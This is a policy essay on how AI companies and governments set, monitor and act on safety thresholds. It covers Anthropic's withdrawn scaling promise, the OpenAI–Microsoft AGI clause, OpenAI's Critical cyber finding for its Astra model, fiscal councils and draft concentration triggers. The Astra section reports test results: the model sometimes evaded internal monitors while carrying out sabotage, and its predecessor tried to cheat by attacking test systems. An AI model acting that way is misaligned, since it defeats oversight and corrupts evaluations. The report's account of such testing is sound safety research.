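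The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), agrees that it was better to withdraw the promise openly than to break it quietly later. But he still calls the withdrawal a broken promise, because people had relied on it. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast. Others had dismissed people who doubted it would ever force a pause. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that he and many colleagues had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, and that this poor judgement deserved criticism.

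The two sides disagree about how much changed. Williams and Freund point out that the escape clause had always made the promise conditional. Mowshowitz answers that under the old clause Anthropic could relax only if a rival was passing the threshold without equivalent safeguards, but it is now willing to pass it first. He seems to be right, since Williams and Freund themselves note that the starting point has moved from strong safeguards that Anthropic might lower to weaker ones that it might raise.

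The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, makes a more serious complaint. He says that Anthropic and its staff used the policy to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. If so, a trigger that the company could withdraw may have replaced a legally binding one, though nobody can say what laws would have passed otherwise. Thomas disputes the complaint. He says the aim was to show that such commitments worked so that legislators could write them into law, and that it was useful to learn that precise thresholds are hard to set years ahead.

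Anthropic mainly lost trust by withdrawing the promise. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies resist written triggers because they reduce flexibility that may prove valuable under competition. Among other measures, he suggests that companies post bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act when a trigger was met. A bond would have made it more expensive for Anthropic to ignore its threshold, but it would have made no difference to the events of February 2026 unless its terms also required Anthropic to forfeit it for rewriting the policy.

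### The clause that would have ended Microsoft's rights

The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft was a contract, so neither company could change it alone. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The definition of AGI in its charter was too vague for a commercial contract, and the companies revised the arrangement several times. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, collects the successive statements:

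| Date | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | In the charter, highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI | Microsoft's licence would not cover AGI |
| 2023 | Systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to the earliest investors, about $100 billion | OpenAI | The same |
| October 2025 | A definition in the contract | OpenAI, with an independent panel to verify | Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights, its share of revenue and its access to research methods |
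| April 2026 | No longer relevant | Nobody | Nothing |

The profit figure, which The Information reported in December 2024, was at least measurable, but a very popular chatbot might earn $100 billion without outperforming people at most work.

OpenAI had an incentive to declare AGI falsely, because it could then have stopped sharing revenue with Microsoft, and the panel protected Microsoft against that. The Anthropic case needed protection against a failure to declare that the threshold had been crossed, because the company making that decision would also have borne the burden of it.

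The companies improved how AGI would be determined, but they also weakened the response. The October 2025 agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, according to OpenAI (2025). Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end in 2030 even if the panel never met. A declaration of AGI would still have been worth a great deal of money, but it would no longer have prevented Microsoft from getting the most powerful systems.

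In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said that the definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed. On 27 April they announced new terms. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI will pay it a capped share of revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the news site The Verge both interpret those words as ending the clause. OpenAI had never declared that it had reached AGI, so the panel had no declaration to verify.

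Dates suit both companies better than an event whose occurrence they could dispute, because dates make the payments easier to plan and leave less to argue about in court. The clause was also meant to protect the public by keeping AGI from becoming one company's commercial property. But the public was not a party to the contract, and the two companies could remove the clause without anyone else's consent.

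### What OpenAI promised to do at "Critical"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

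OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes safeguards for High models in some detail, but for Critical models it calls for OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 commentary on the new text, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to the Critical thresholds. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached them.

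OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. The framework also has a clause about rivals, which is narrower than Anthropic's. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparable model without them. It must say so publicly, must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and must stay more protective than the rival.

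### Four weeks in August 2026

On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It tightened its security controls, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this was the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

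Several of the pauses that August were caused by the July attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI stopped some research that let models run code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links this pause to the attack. The threshold led more directly to the restrictions on Astra itself, a significant number of which were still holding up work on 18 August. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold, and attributed its slower pace to both the attack and the threshold.

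These steps required substantial extra computation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the amount needed for monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of the computation being monitored, so a set of Astra agents running on 1,000 chips would need about 200 more to monitor them.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later it confirmed that Astra was Critical. In tests by experts, the model had used previously unknown flaws to break out of a well-protected browser and take full control of a well-protected operating system. In the same announcement OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release, and on 3 September it released what it called "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" (*Safety overview* (2026)).

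The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use Astra for such work, and planned to extend access to more people who defend computer systems. The safeguards also burden customers. OpenAI warned that its monitors might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports.

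### How far did OpenAI follow its own text?

| What the 2025 framework said | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Add safeguards during development if a model is forecast to reach Critical | Did so from 7 August, before it had confirmed the finding |
| Halt further development until it has specified Critical safeguards | Paused work that fell short of its new controls and continued the rest |
| Expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical | Was still rewriting it on 18 August |
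| Reduce the risk of severe harm sufficiently before release | Judged that it had, and released Astra |

OpenAI followed the first instruction well. It publicly declared the possible crossing within a day, without waiting for certainty.

Whether OpenAI met the halt requirement is harder to judge. Most readers would take "halt further development" to mean stopping all work on the model, and OpenAI never did that. But the text requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified the necessary safeguards, so on a literal reading the company could end the halt by writing them down. OpenAI announced new controls on the same day it announced the danger. The late update also makes its conduct harder to judge. If OpenAI had settled the Critical standard in 2025, outsiders could have compared what it did in August with a rule written before Astra existed. Instead, it wrote the requirements while it was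 deciding what to pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the framework dated from 2023.

The framework allowed the release if the safeguards were sufficient, but the evidence that they were was mixed. When testers tried to jailbreak Astra for cyber attacks, it refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That left about one attempt in twelve for other filters to stop. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to cheat in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none.

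But Astra was harder to monitor. Monitoring was one of the safeguards the release depended on, and when testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage, it sometimes succeeded. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

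Even so, this is the best evidence so far that an AI company will declare its own threshold crossed and make a sacrifice in response. This was easier because the response took weeks, while the pause that Anthropic feared might have taken years. Governments likewise accepted small cuts from budget triggers but cancelled large ones. The attack on Hugging Face had also just shown what such models could do, so OpenAI had less doubt about whether the threshold had been crossed.

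The third circumstance is that OpenAI was protecting itself. The framework warns that a Critical model could be used to hack the company's own infrastructure, and after July nobody could dismiss the legal and political risks of another attack. A developer that crosses a concentration threshold has the opposite incentive, because a larger share of the world's computing power makes it richer and more secure, while the losses fall on people outside the company.

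### Promises to share the lead and the profits

Two older proposals deal with concentration more directly. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI says it will stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. It suggests a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical condition and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

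OpenAI would decide both whether a rival had reached those odds and whether it was safety-conscious enough to help. It has never announced that any rival qualifies. Willison found in April 2026 that the charter had not changed since at least March 2019, so the pledge appears to still be in place. If OpenAI ever acted on the pledge, the race might become less dangerous, but two of the leading developers would be working on one project. A concentration trigger might then require the authorities to intervene.

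The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors proposed in 2020, is a binding contract in which an AI company would agree to give away part of its profits if they ever exceeded a very high threshold, such as 1 per cent of the world's yearly output. That is about $1.2 trillion today, far more than any company has earned in a year. A company that owed 20 per cent of everything above that threshold would pay $100 billion on profits of $1.7 trillion. Signing should cost companies little now, while such profits look unlikely, but they could later try to stay under the threshold by moving profits to affiliates.

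No leading AI company appears to have signed such a clause. The nearest equivalent was OpenAI's cap on what investors could earn, which also led to the $100 billion definition of AGI. Profits above the cap would have gone to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares when it restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit received about a quarter of the company and will get more if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

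## Who could be trusted to measure the thresholds, and who to act on them?

AI companies have mostly measured their own models, decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and carried out the response themselves. Governments used to do much the same with their budgets. Many now leave part of the measuring to an independent fiscal council, a small public body of economists that checks official forecasts and reports whether the government is keeping to its own limits on deficits and debt. A council can't change a tax or cut a programme, so its record is a good guide to how much a monitor can achieve by measuring alone.

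### What protects a fiscal council

The IMF (2025) counts 54 fiscal councils, more than twice as many as in 2010. According to *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (2025), a typical council has about six members, and 78 per cent of councils monitor compliance with fiscal rules. A government that dislikes a council's findings can replace its members, cut its budget, withhold data or ignore it, and each requires a different safeguard.

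Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has most of these features. The chancellor, who runs the Treasury, needs a parliamentary committee's consent to appoint or dismiss the OBR's leaders. The OBR has a legal right to the government information it reasonably needs. The government must either adopt the OBR's forecasts as its own or explain to Parliament why it disagrees.

In September 2022 the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without an OBR forecast, although the OBR had offered to prepare one. The pound fell to a record low against the dollar, and Kwarteng lost his job three weeks after the announcement. Since 2024 the OBR has had to publish its own assessment if the government announces, without requesting a forecast, permanent measures worth at least 1 per cent of yearly output.

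The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has much weaker legal protection. The leaders of the two chambers appoint its director, either chamber can vote to remove the director, and Congress sets its budget every year. It relies more on the reputation it has built since 1974, and on each party wanting honest estimates when the other is in power. Congress can still choose a different way to measure costs. In 2025 the CBO estimated that the July tax law would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years, but Senate Republicans measured the bill against a baseline in which expiring tax cuts continued anyway, so extending them appeared to cost nothing.

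Most of the EU's national councils are newer, and many exist because EU laws of 2011 and 2013 required independent monitoring. *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018) found that these newer bodies were more likely than older ones to have protected budgets and guaranteed access to data, though some were short of money and staff. Many governments must also "comply or explain", as Britain's must. Beetsma and colleagues describe the results as mixed.

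### Do councils change what governments do?

Debrun and Kinda (2014), in *Strengthening Post-Crisis Fiscal Credibility*, built the first cross-country dataset of fiscal councils and found that well-designed councils were associated with stronger public finances. Beetsma and colleagues studied EU countries, comparing forecasts with later estimates of what happened. They controlled for lasting differences between countries and for shocks that hit all of them in the same year.

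They found that forecasts of the budget balance before interest were more accurate where there was a council, by about 1 per cent of national output, or roughly two-thirds of the average error. Governments with a council also did better against their limits on deficits and spending, again by about 1 per cent of output, but not against their limits on debt. The improvement against deficit and spending limits was no longer clear once the researchers allowed for forecast errors, which suggests that councils work largely by making it harder to base a budget on overoptimistic forecasts. Both main results are statistically weak, because if councils had no effect, chance would still produce results this strong between one time in twenty and one in ten.

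One of their results is a warning for anyone designing a trigger. For forecasts of economic growth, the estimated effect of a council on optimism is

−0.84 + 0.26 × R percentage points,

where R is an index of how tightly fiscal rules bind the government. A council reduces optimism by 0.84 points when R is zero, by about 0.3 when R is 2, and not at all once R passes 3.2. Beetsma and colleagues suggest that a stricter rule gives a government more reason to evade it through a rosy forecast, and so leaves the council with a harder job. These estimates are no more certain than the others, but the explanation is plausible. If crossing 40 per cent leads to a break-up, a developer will fight much harder over the measurement than if it leads to a published report.

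It is also possible that councils don't cause any of this. A careful new government may create a council and cut the deficit in the same year, and controlling for lasting differences between countries doesn't rule that out. The EU's legal requirement offers a better test, because countries that had to create a council didn't do so out of a preference for fiscal discipline. Beetsma and colleagues tried to compare these councils with the ones countries created voluntarily, but had too few to get a reliable answer.

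Eichengreen and Gupta, in *The IMF's Advice on Fiscal Rules and Institutions*, review other studies of EU countries. One found that fiscal councils were associated with stronger budgets only if they were sufficiently independent, and another found a larger effect where a council had existed for longer. A new AI monitor would start without an established reputation, and the field may change a great deal before the monitor earns one.

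According to the IMF, about 60 per cent of advanced economies broke their debt rules between 2014 and 2019, when fiscal councils were already common in Europe. There is better evidence that councils make fiscal figures more accurate than that they improve governments' conduct.

### How governments disable a monitor

Hungary created a well-regarded fiscal council in 2009, led by György Kopits, a former IMF economist. The council criticised the budget plans of the Orbán government that took office in 2010, and by the end of that year parliament had cut nearly all its funding. Its economists lost their jobs. The council kept its name, but its members became the central bank governor, the head of the state audit office and a chair chosen by the country's president. The 2016 IMF data that Beetsma and colleagues used list it only as a council active since 2009.

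The new constitution then gave this weakened council a veto over the budget. The president may dissolve parliament if it fails to pass a budget by 31 March, so critics feared that Fidesz appointees could bring down a later government by vetoing its budget. If the wrong people control a monitor that can also act, it can help entrench the incumbents it should restrain.

Statistical agencies are exposed in similar ways. On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth for July and cut its earlier figures for May and June by a total of 258,000 jobs. President Trump claimed without evidence that the numbers were rigged, and dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. The law gave her a four-year term "unless sooner removed". Career staff compile the figures, so her dismissal probably did little to the numbers, but every later commissioner knows that an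 unwelcome figure can lead to dismissal.

In Greece the threat came from prosecutors. Andreas Georgiou took over the statistics office in 2010 and put the 2009 deficit at about 15 per cent of output, a figure the EU's statisticians accepted. Greek politicians accused him of inflating it. In 2017 a court gave him a suspended two-year sentence for publishing the figure without a vote of the office's board. He needed legal immunity for figures produced in good faith, since protection from dismissal would not have helped him.

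A law that requires officials to use a figure can protect its measurement. The government shutdown of autumn 2025 halted most work at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which never published an unemployment rate for October. But the bureau recalled staff to finish the September price index, because the annual increase in Social Security pensions depended on it. If a trigger requires a figure by a fixed date and millions of people are waiting for the result, officials have a strong reason to keep measuring.

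### Is it safer to have several monitors?

Argentina shows the value of having a rival source measure the same thing. In 2007 its government replaced officials responsible for the consumer price index, and reported inflation then stayed suspiciously low. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected supermarket prices from the internet and found inflation of about 20 per cent a year up to early 2011, while the official figure was about 8 per cent. The government fined private consultancies that published higher estimates. Opposition legislators, who had parliamentary immunity, began announcing the average of those estimates.

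Suppose a developer or a government has a 20 per cent chance of capturing any one monitor, independently of the others, and an honest monitor has a 10 per cent chance of giving a false alarm. The law could rely on one monitor or on three:

| Rule | Chance that captured monitors can block a true alarm | Chance of a false alarm if all are honest |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 0.8% | 27% |
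| At least two of three | 10% | 3% |

Requiring two of three monitors to agree is better on both counts than using a single monitor. But as with linked indicators, the benefit disappears if all three rely on the same data.

Competition among monitors can also make monitoring less accurate when the company being monitored chooses the monitor. Credit-rating agencies earn most of their fees from the companies whose debt they rate. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as a third agency, Fitch, won business from the two market leaders, the leaders' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. Several monitors help only if nobody can shop among them for a favourable reading, so the law has to name the monitors in advance and specify how to combine their figures.

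### Who could measure AI?

Several organisations already measure something relevant, but none was set up to monitor reversibility.

| Candidate | Access to data | Who pays | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary agreements with developers | British government | What models can do and how well their safeguards work |
| EU AI Office | Legal power to demand information and test models | EU budget | Training compute, risks from models and compliance with the AI Act |
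| METR, an American nonprofit | Voluntary agreements | Donors | How long and difficult a task AI systems can complete |
| Epoch AI, a research nonprofit | Mostly public sources | Grants and commissioned work | Training compute, chips and data centres |
| V-Dem, based at the University of Gothenburg | Public information and expert judgement | Research grants, some from governments | The quality of elections and other parts of democracy |
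| Evaluators embedded in AI companies | Whatever each company allows | Depends on the agreement | Unreleased models and internal practice |
| Auditors under state laws | Whatever the law requires companies to show | Usually the audited company | Compliance with safety rules |

The bodies with the best access are the least independent of governments. The EU AI Office can demand documents and run its own tests, but it is part of the European Commission, which also wants European AI companies to succeed. The UK institute belongs to a government department and has no statutory power to enter a company or demand access to a model. Either could test models competently while its government preferred not to know how dependent it had become on the company that developed them.

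METR and Epoch AI are more independent of governments but depend more on developers' goodwill. METR doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, but it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its August 2025 report on GPT-5 before publication, a condition it had not accepted for its other reports. OpenAI funded Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI, and had access to most of the problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them learned this only after OpenAI had announced a high score, and Epoch accepted that it should have been more open. Neither case shows that anyone altered a result, but a monitor whose figure determined whether a company faced a break-up would need stricter rules on funding and publication.

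Epoch AI is the most useful of these bodies for measuring concentration. It estimates computing capacity from satellite images, building permits and company accounts. Such an estimate might be wrong by 10 percentage points, which is too imprecise for a legal finding that a 40 per cent threshold has been crossed. It could still show that an official figure of 25 per cent was implausible, much as Cavallo's prices did in Argentina. The official figure would have to come from a body that can compel chip makers and data-centre owners to answer, such as a statistics office or a competition authority.

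V-Dem asks thousands of experts to rate countries on detailed questions, then uses a statistical model to adjust for how strictly each expert scores. It doesn't need permission from the governments it rates. But it publishes each March for the previous calendar year, so a change to an electoral law in January appears in the data about 14 months later. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that more objective indicators, such as how often incumbents lose, showed little of the global decline in democracy that expert ratings did, and that the experts might have become more pessimistic. V-Dem's researchers replied that objective indicators can miss the subtle methods modern incumbents use. Both could be partly right, but a government facing a penalty would cite Little and Meng's argument.

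In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match it. Embedded evaluators could see models and practices that no outsider sees, but a company that grants access voluntarily can narrow or end it. The evaluators would need the right to publish without approval and to report to a regulator if the company removed them. Evaluators who work alongside a company's engineers for years may also come to share their outlook, a familiar risk for bank supervisors.

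Outside auditors also have a role under new laws in California and Illinois. A legal requirement is harder for a company to withdraw, but an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. A state could copy all three changes for AI without finding more expert auditors.

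Nobody on the list measures fallback capacity. AI companies know how much a ministry uses their systems, but not whether its staff could manage without them. A national audit office is the most natural candidate, since it can already inspect departments and usually reports to parliament rather than to ministers.

### Who should act?

A monitor can at most establish that a threshold has been crossed. The possible actors differ in how quickly they can respond and in what they gain by not responding:

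| Actor | Why it might act | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers | They can move quickly, and voters know whom to blame | They may benefit from the arrangement, or depend on the developer |
| Independent agency | Its leaders don't face the next election | The government may replace them or cut their budget |
| Court | Judges are usually hard to dismiss | Somebody has to sue, and cases take years |
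| Legislature | It can change the law and remove ministers | Its majority often supports the government |
| Foreign governments | They don't answer to the government at fault | They protect allies and their own interests |
| Default written into law | Nobody has to decide | A legislature can cancel it, and it can't design a complicated remedy |

A legislature is more useful if a minority can start the response. In Germany, a quarter of the federal parliament's members can require it to set up a committee of inquiry, even if the governing majority objects. Such a right suits investigation and disclosure, but it would be much riskier for breaking up a company, because an opposition party could use it to punish a company that supported its rivals.

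Default responses are rarer than their record would justify. *Fiscal Rules, Robust Correction Mechanisms, and Sovereign Spreads* (Acalin, Martinez and Roch, 2025) finds that only six of more than 120 countries with fiscal rules have a robust mechanism that requires tighter budgets as fiscal risk rises: Armenia, Costa Rica, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Poland and Slovakia. The IMF reports that sound mechanisms like these can lower a government's "spread", the extra interest it pays compared with a safe borrower, by a quarter, for example from 2 percentage points to 1.5. Investors seem to believe that these governments will act, though six countries are a small sample.

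An independent agency has long been the usual compromise between a minister who may not want to act and a default that leaves no room for judgement, but in the United States that compromise is now much weaker.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court had upheld that limit in 1935. The Court overturned that precedent by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. The majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and that the president must be able to remove those who exercise his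 power.

The majority argued that presidential control makes agencies accountable, because voters know whom to blame and can vote the president out. Chief Justice Roberts added that agencies shielded from the president don't escape politics, because they tend to become more dependent on Congress. Slaughter had argued that independence lets commissioners decide on the facts and the merits, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the ruling gives the president "a power unknown even to the English Crown" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies*, 2026).

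The accountability argument is fairly strong when a reversibility trigger is tied to market concentration, since voters can punish a president who protects a monopolist. But the argument depends on voters still being able to remove the person they blame, so it is weak when the trigger is tied to electoral competition.

The Court left open whether the Federal Reserve is an exception. Ballotpedia reports that on the same day, the Court voted five to four to keep in place an order that prevents Trump from removing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while her case continues. Even if the exception holds, it might not cover an AI trigger that Congress gave to the Federal Reserve, because the Court tied it to the history of the early national banks, which is unrelated to regulating technology companies.

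Suppose the 40 per cent law made the FTC responsible for the determination. A president who wanted to spare the leading developer could dismiss commissioners until the rest complied. This would be easier than a formal override because he wouldn't need a vote in Congress or have to publish his reasons. The Department of Justice, the other federal antitrust agency, already answered to the president. A statutory deadline therefore matters more than it did before the ruling. If the FTC missed it, a harmed competitor might persuade a court to order a decision, although the court generally couldn't dictate the outcome.

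The ruling leaves more room for independent measurement. The Supreme Court accepted that Congress may have independent bodies to assist its work, and distinguished powers to investigate and inform from the power to enforce. Congress could probably create an office, modelled on the CBO, to publish each developer's share of computing power. But it couldn't safely make that office's figure binding on the president, because the Court struck down a similar arrangement in *Bowsher v. Synar*.

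One way around this might be to have courts act on the finding. Once the office reported a share above 40 per cent, state attorneys general and competitors could sue, and a federal judge, who has life tenure, would presume that the developer was dominant. The president couldn't stop such a case by dismissing anyone. The design might not survive, though, because the Court declined to define where executive power ends. Court cases would also still be slow.

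Other countries are free to protect their agencies better, but their ministers still find ways to influence those agencies. In January 2025 the British government, which wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, pushed out the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority. It appointed Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, as interim chair.

### Should the same body measure and act?

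The case for separating measurement from response is that a body that must carry out a response has a reason not to find that one is due. Karnofsky described this pressure at Anthropic. American bank regulators had most of the failing banks on their watch lists but often didn't act, and outsiders couldn't complain because the lists were secret. A body that only monitors is judged mainly on whether its figures are right, and it doesn't have to defend an unpopular break-up.

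There are good arguments for having one body both measure and act. Honest measurement alone may achieve nothing, as with Medicare's funding warnings. Passing findings from one body to another also takes time, so the threshold would have to be set lower. An authority that gathers the evidence itself will know more about which remedy would work. Under the Digital Markets Act, the European Commission both verifies companies' figures and designates gatekeepers, and it kept to its timetable in the first round.

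Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a single authority has a 50 per cent chance of declaring a true crossing and responding to it. A separate monitor reports the crossing honestly 90 per cent of the time, but the minister who receives the report acts on only 40 per cent of such reports. The chance of a response is then 0.9 × 0.4, or 36 per cent, so separation alone makes a response less likely. Now suppose the monitor's report starts a default response, which the legislature lets stand 80 per cent of the time. The chance rises to 72 per cent. But the developer will put more pressure on a monitor whose figures have direct consequences, as Beetsma and colleagues' result on strict rules suggests. If that pressure cuts honest reporting to 70 per cent, the chance of a response falls to 56 per cent, which is still better than under the single authority. The single authority does better if honest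 reporting falls below 62.5 per cent.

A legislature that makes a response automatic should therefore protect the monitor in the same law, by giving it a budget fixed for several years, a legal right to data, immunity for publishing honest figures, and terms of office that outlast an election. Hungary's council lost its staff less than two years after it was created, when few people outside the profession yet relied on its work.

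## What would triggers for AI concentration, lost fallback capacity and declining electoral competition look like?

Even a well-protected monitor needs an exact rule to apply. The table gives a draft rule for each of the three losses, and all thresholds are illustrative.

| Part | Frontier concentration | Lost fallback capacity | Declining electoral competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Computing power, revenue, and independent developers near the frontier | Work that a service completes in a week-long drill without its AI system | V-Dem's electoral democracy index, and a list of events |
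| Threshold | Any two of these: one developer uses 40% of the leading developers' computing power, or two use 40% of the world's; one earns 40% of generative AI revenue; fewer than four independent developers are near the frontier | Below 70% of normal output, or twice the normal error rate | The index falls by 0.10 more than in the median country, or a listed event occurs |
| Who measures | Statistics office | National audit office | V-Dem for the index, a regional organisation's staff for the events |
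| Determination | Within 30 days of each quarter's figures | Within 30 days of the drill | Within 30 days of publication or the event |
| Response | Antitrust inquiry with compulsory data access, reporting within nine months | Publication of the result and a recovery plan | Member governments meet, and the government concerned answers in writing |
| Default | The inquiry opens on the 30th day | A missed drill counts as a failed one | The meeting takes place on the 60th day |
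| Override | Two-thirds of the legislature, for six months | 90 days' delay to repair a security weakness | Two-thirds of the other members |
| Stand-down | No more than one test holds for a year | Two successful drills in a row | Two years without a listed event or a further fall |

### Frontier concentration: 40 per cent of what?

The 40 per cent law in the earlier examples left open which chips to count, and the answer changes the result a great deal.

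Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading American developers used in December 2025, in units equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. OpenAI used about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. OpenAI had 28 per cent of the five developers' total. The HHI, the sum of the squared percentage shares, was about 2,220, which is between the values for four and five firms of equal size.

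These developers used less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest probably ran advertising systems, smaller language models and other kinds of AI. If about 16 million H100 equivalents were in operation, OpenAI's share was 11 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Google owns the most, about a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI also found that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together own 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

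Anthropic leads on revenue, so this measure again has a different leader. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $65 billion and OpenAI's at over $40 billion, in a generative AI market approaching $200 billion. MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* gives the two companies 89 per cent of the revenue of 34 start-ups, a group that excludes Google and Microsoft.

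The number of developers near the frontier depends on what "near" means. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) ranks developers by the votes of people who compare two models' answers. In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI (now SpaceXAI), Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another. Under the usual rating formula, voters would prefer the first developer's answer to the fourth's only 53 per cent of the time. Alibaba and DeepSeek were a little further behind, and voters would prefer the leader's answer to DeepSeek's 61 per cent of the time. Both are Chinese, so an American hospital might not treat them as real alternatives, which would reduce the count from six to four.

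| Measure | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used by the five developers | OpenAI, 28% | 2,220 |
| Computing power used, out of the world total | OpenAI, 11% | 325 from the five developers |
| Computing power owned, out of the world total | Google, 25% | 1,150 to 1,700 from the five largest owners |
| Revenue of 34 start-ups | Anthropic, about 50% | 4,000 from the top two |
| Revenue of the whole generative AI market | Anthropic, about 33% | 1,460 from the top two |
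| Developers near the frontier, counted equally | 17% or 25% | 1,667 for six, 2,500 for four |

American merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800, and these readings fall on both sides of that line. A developer, a rival and a minister could each choose an accurate figure that suits them. The draft therefore sets three tests and requires two to be met before the inquiry opens. The inquiry would not open on these figures, because no developer has 40 per cent of either total and four remain near the frontier. If the law counted only start-ups' revenue, one test would already be met, and the inquiry would open as soon as one of the four fell behind.

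Voters' preferences are also a weak measure of capability, since a model can write pleasant answers and still fail at long research tasks. A working law would need to base that count on harder tests.

Computing power can change hands without a merger. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. If nothing else had changed since December 2025, the lease would have raised the HHI by about 140 points. A merger that raised it this much in this market would meet the American presumption of harm. The lease also makes it harder to call the two companies independent.

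A test based on shares of the leading developers' chips can also miss a rise in the top two developers' share of the world total, so the draft adds a second test based on that total. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the top two start with 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and their share grows by a third each year. They would have about 80 per cent within five years, even if their shares among the leading developers stayed the same. At that growth rate, if the point of no return were 70 per cent, the lead-time rule would set the threshold at 39 per cent for a response that took two years and 17 per cent for one that took five. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15 to 20 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025.

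### Why an inquiry rather than a break-up?

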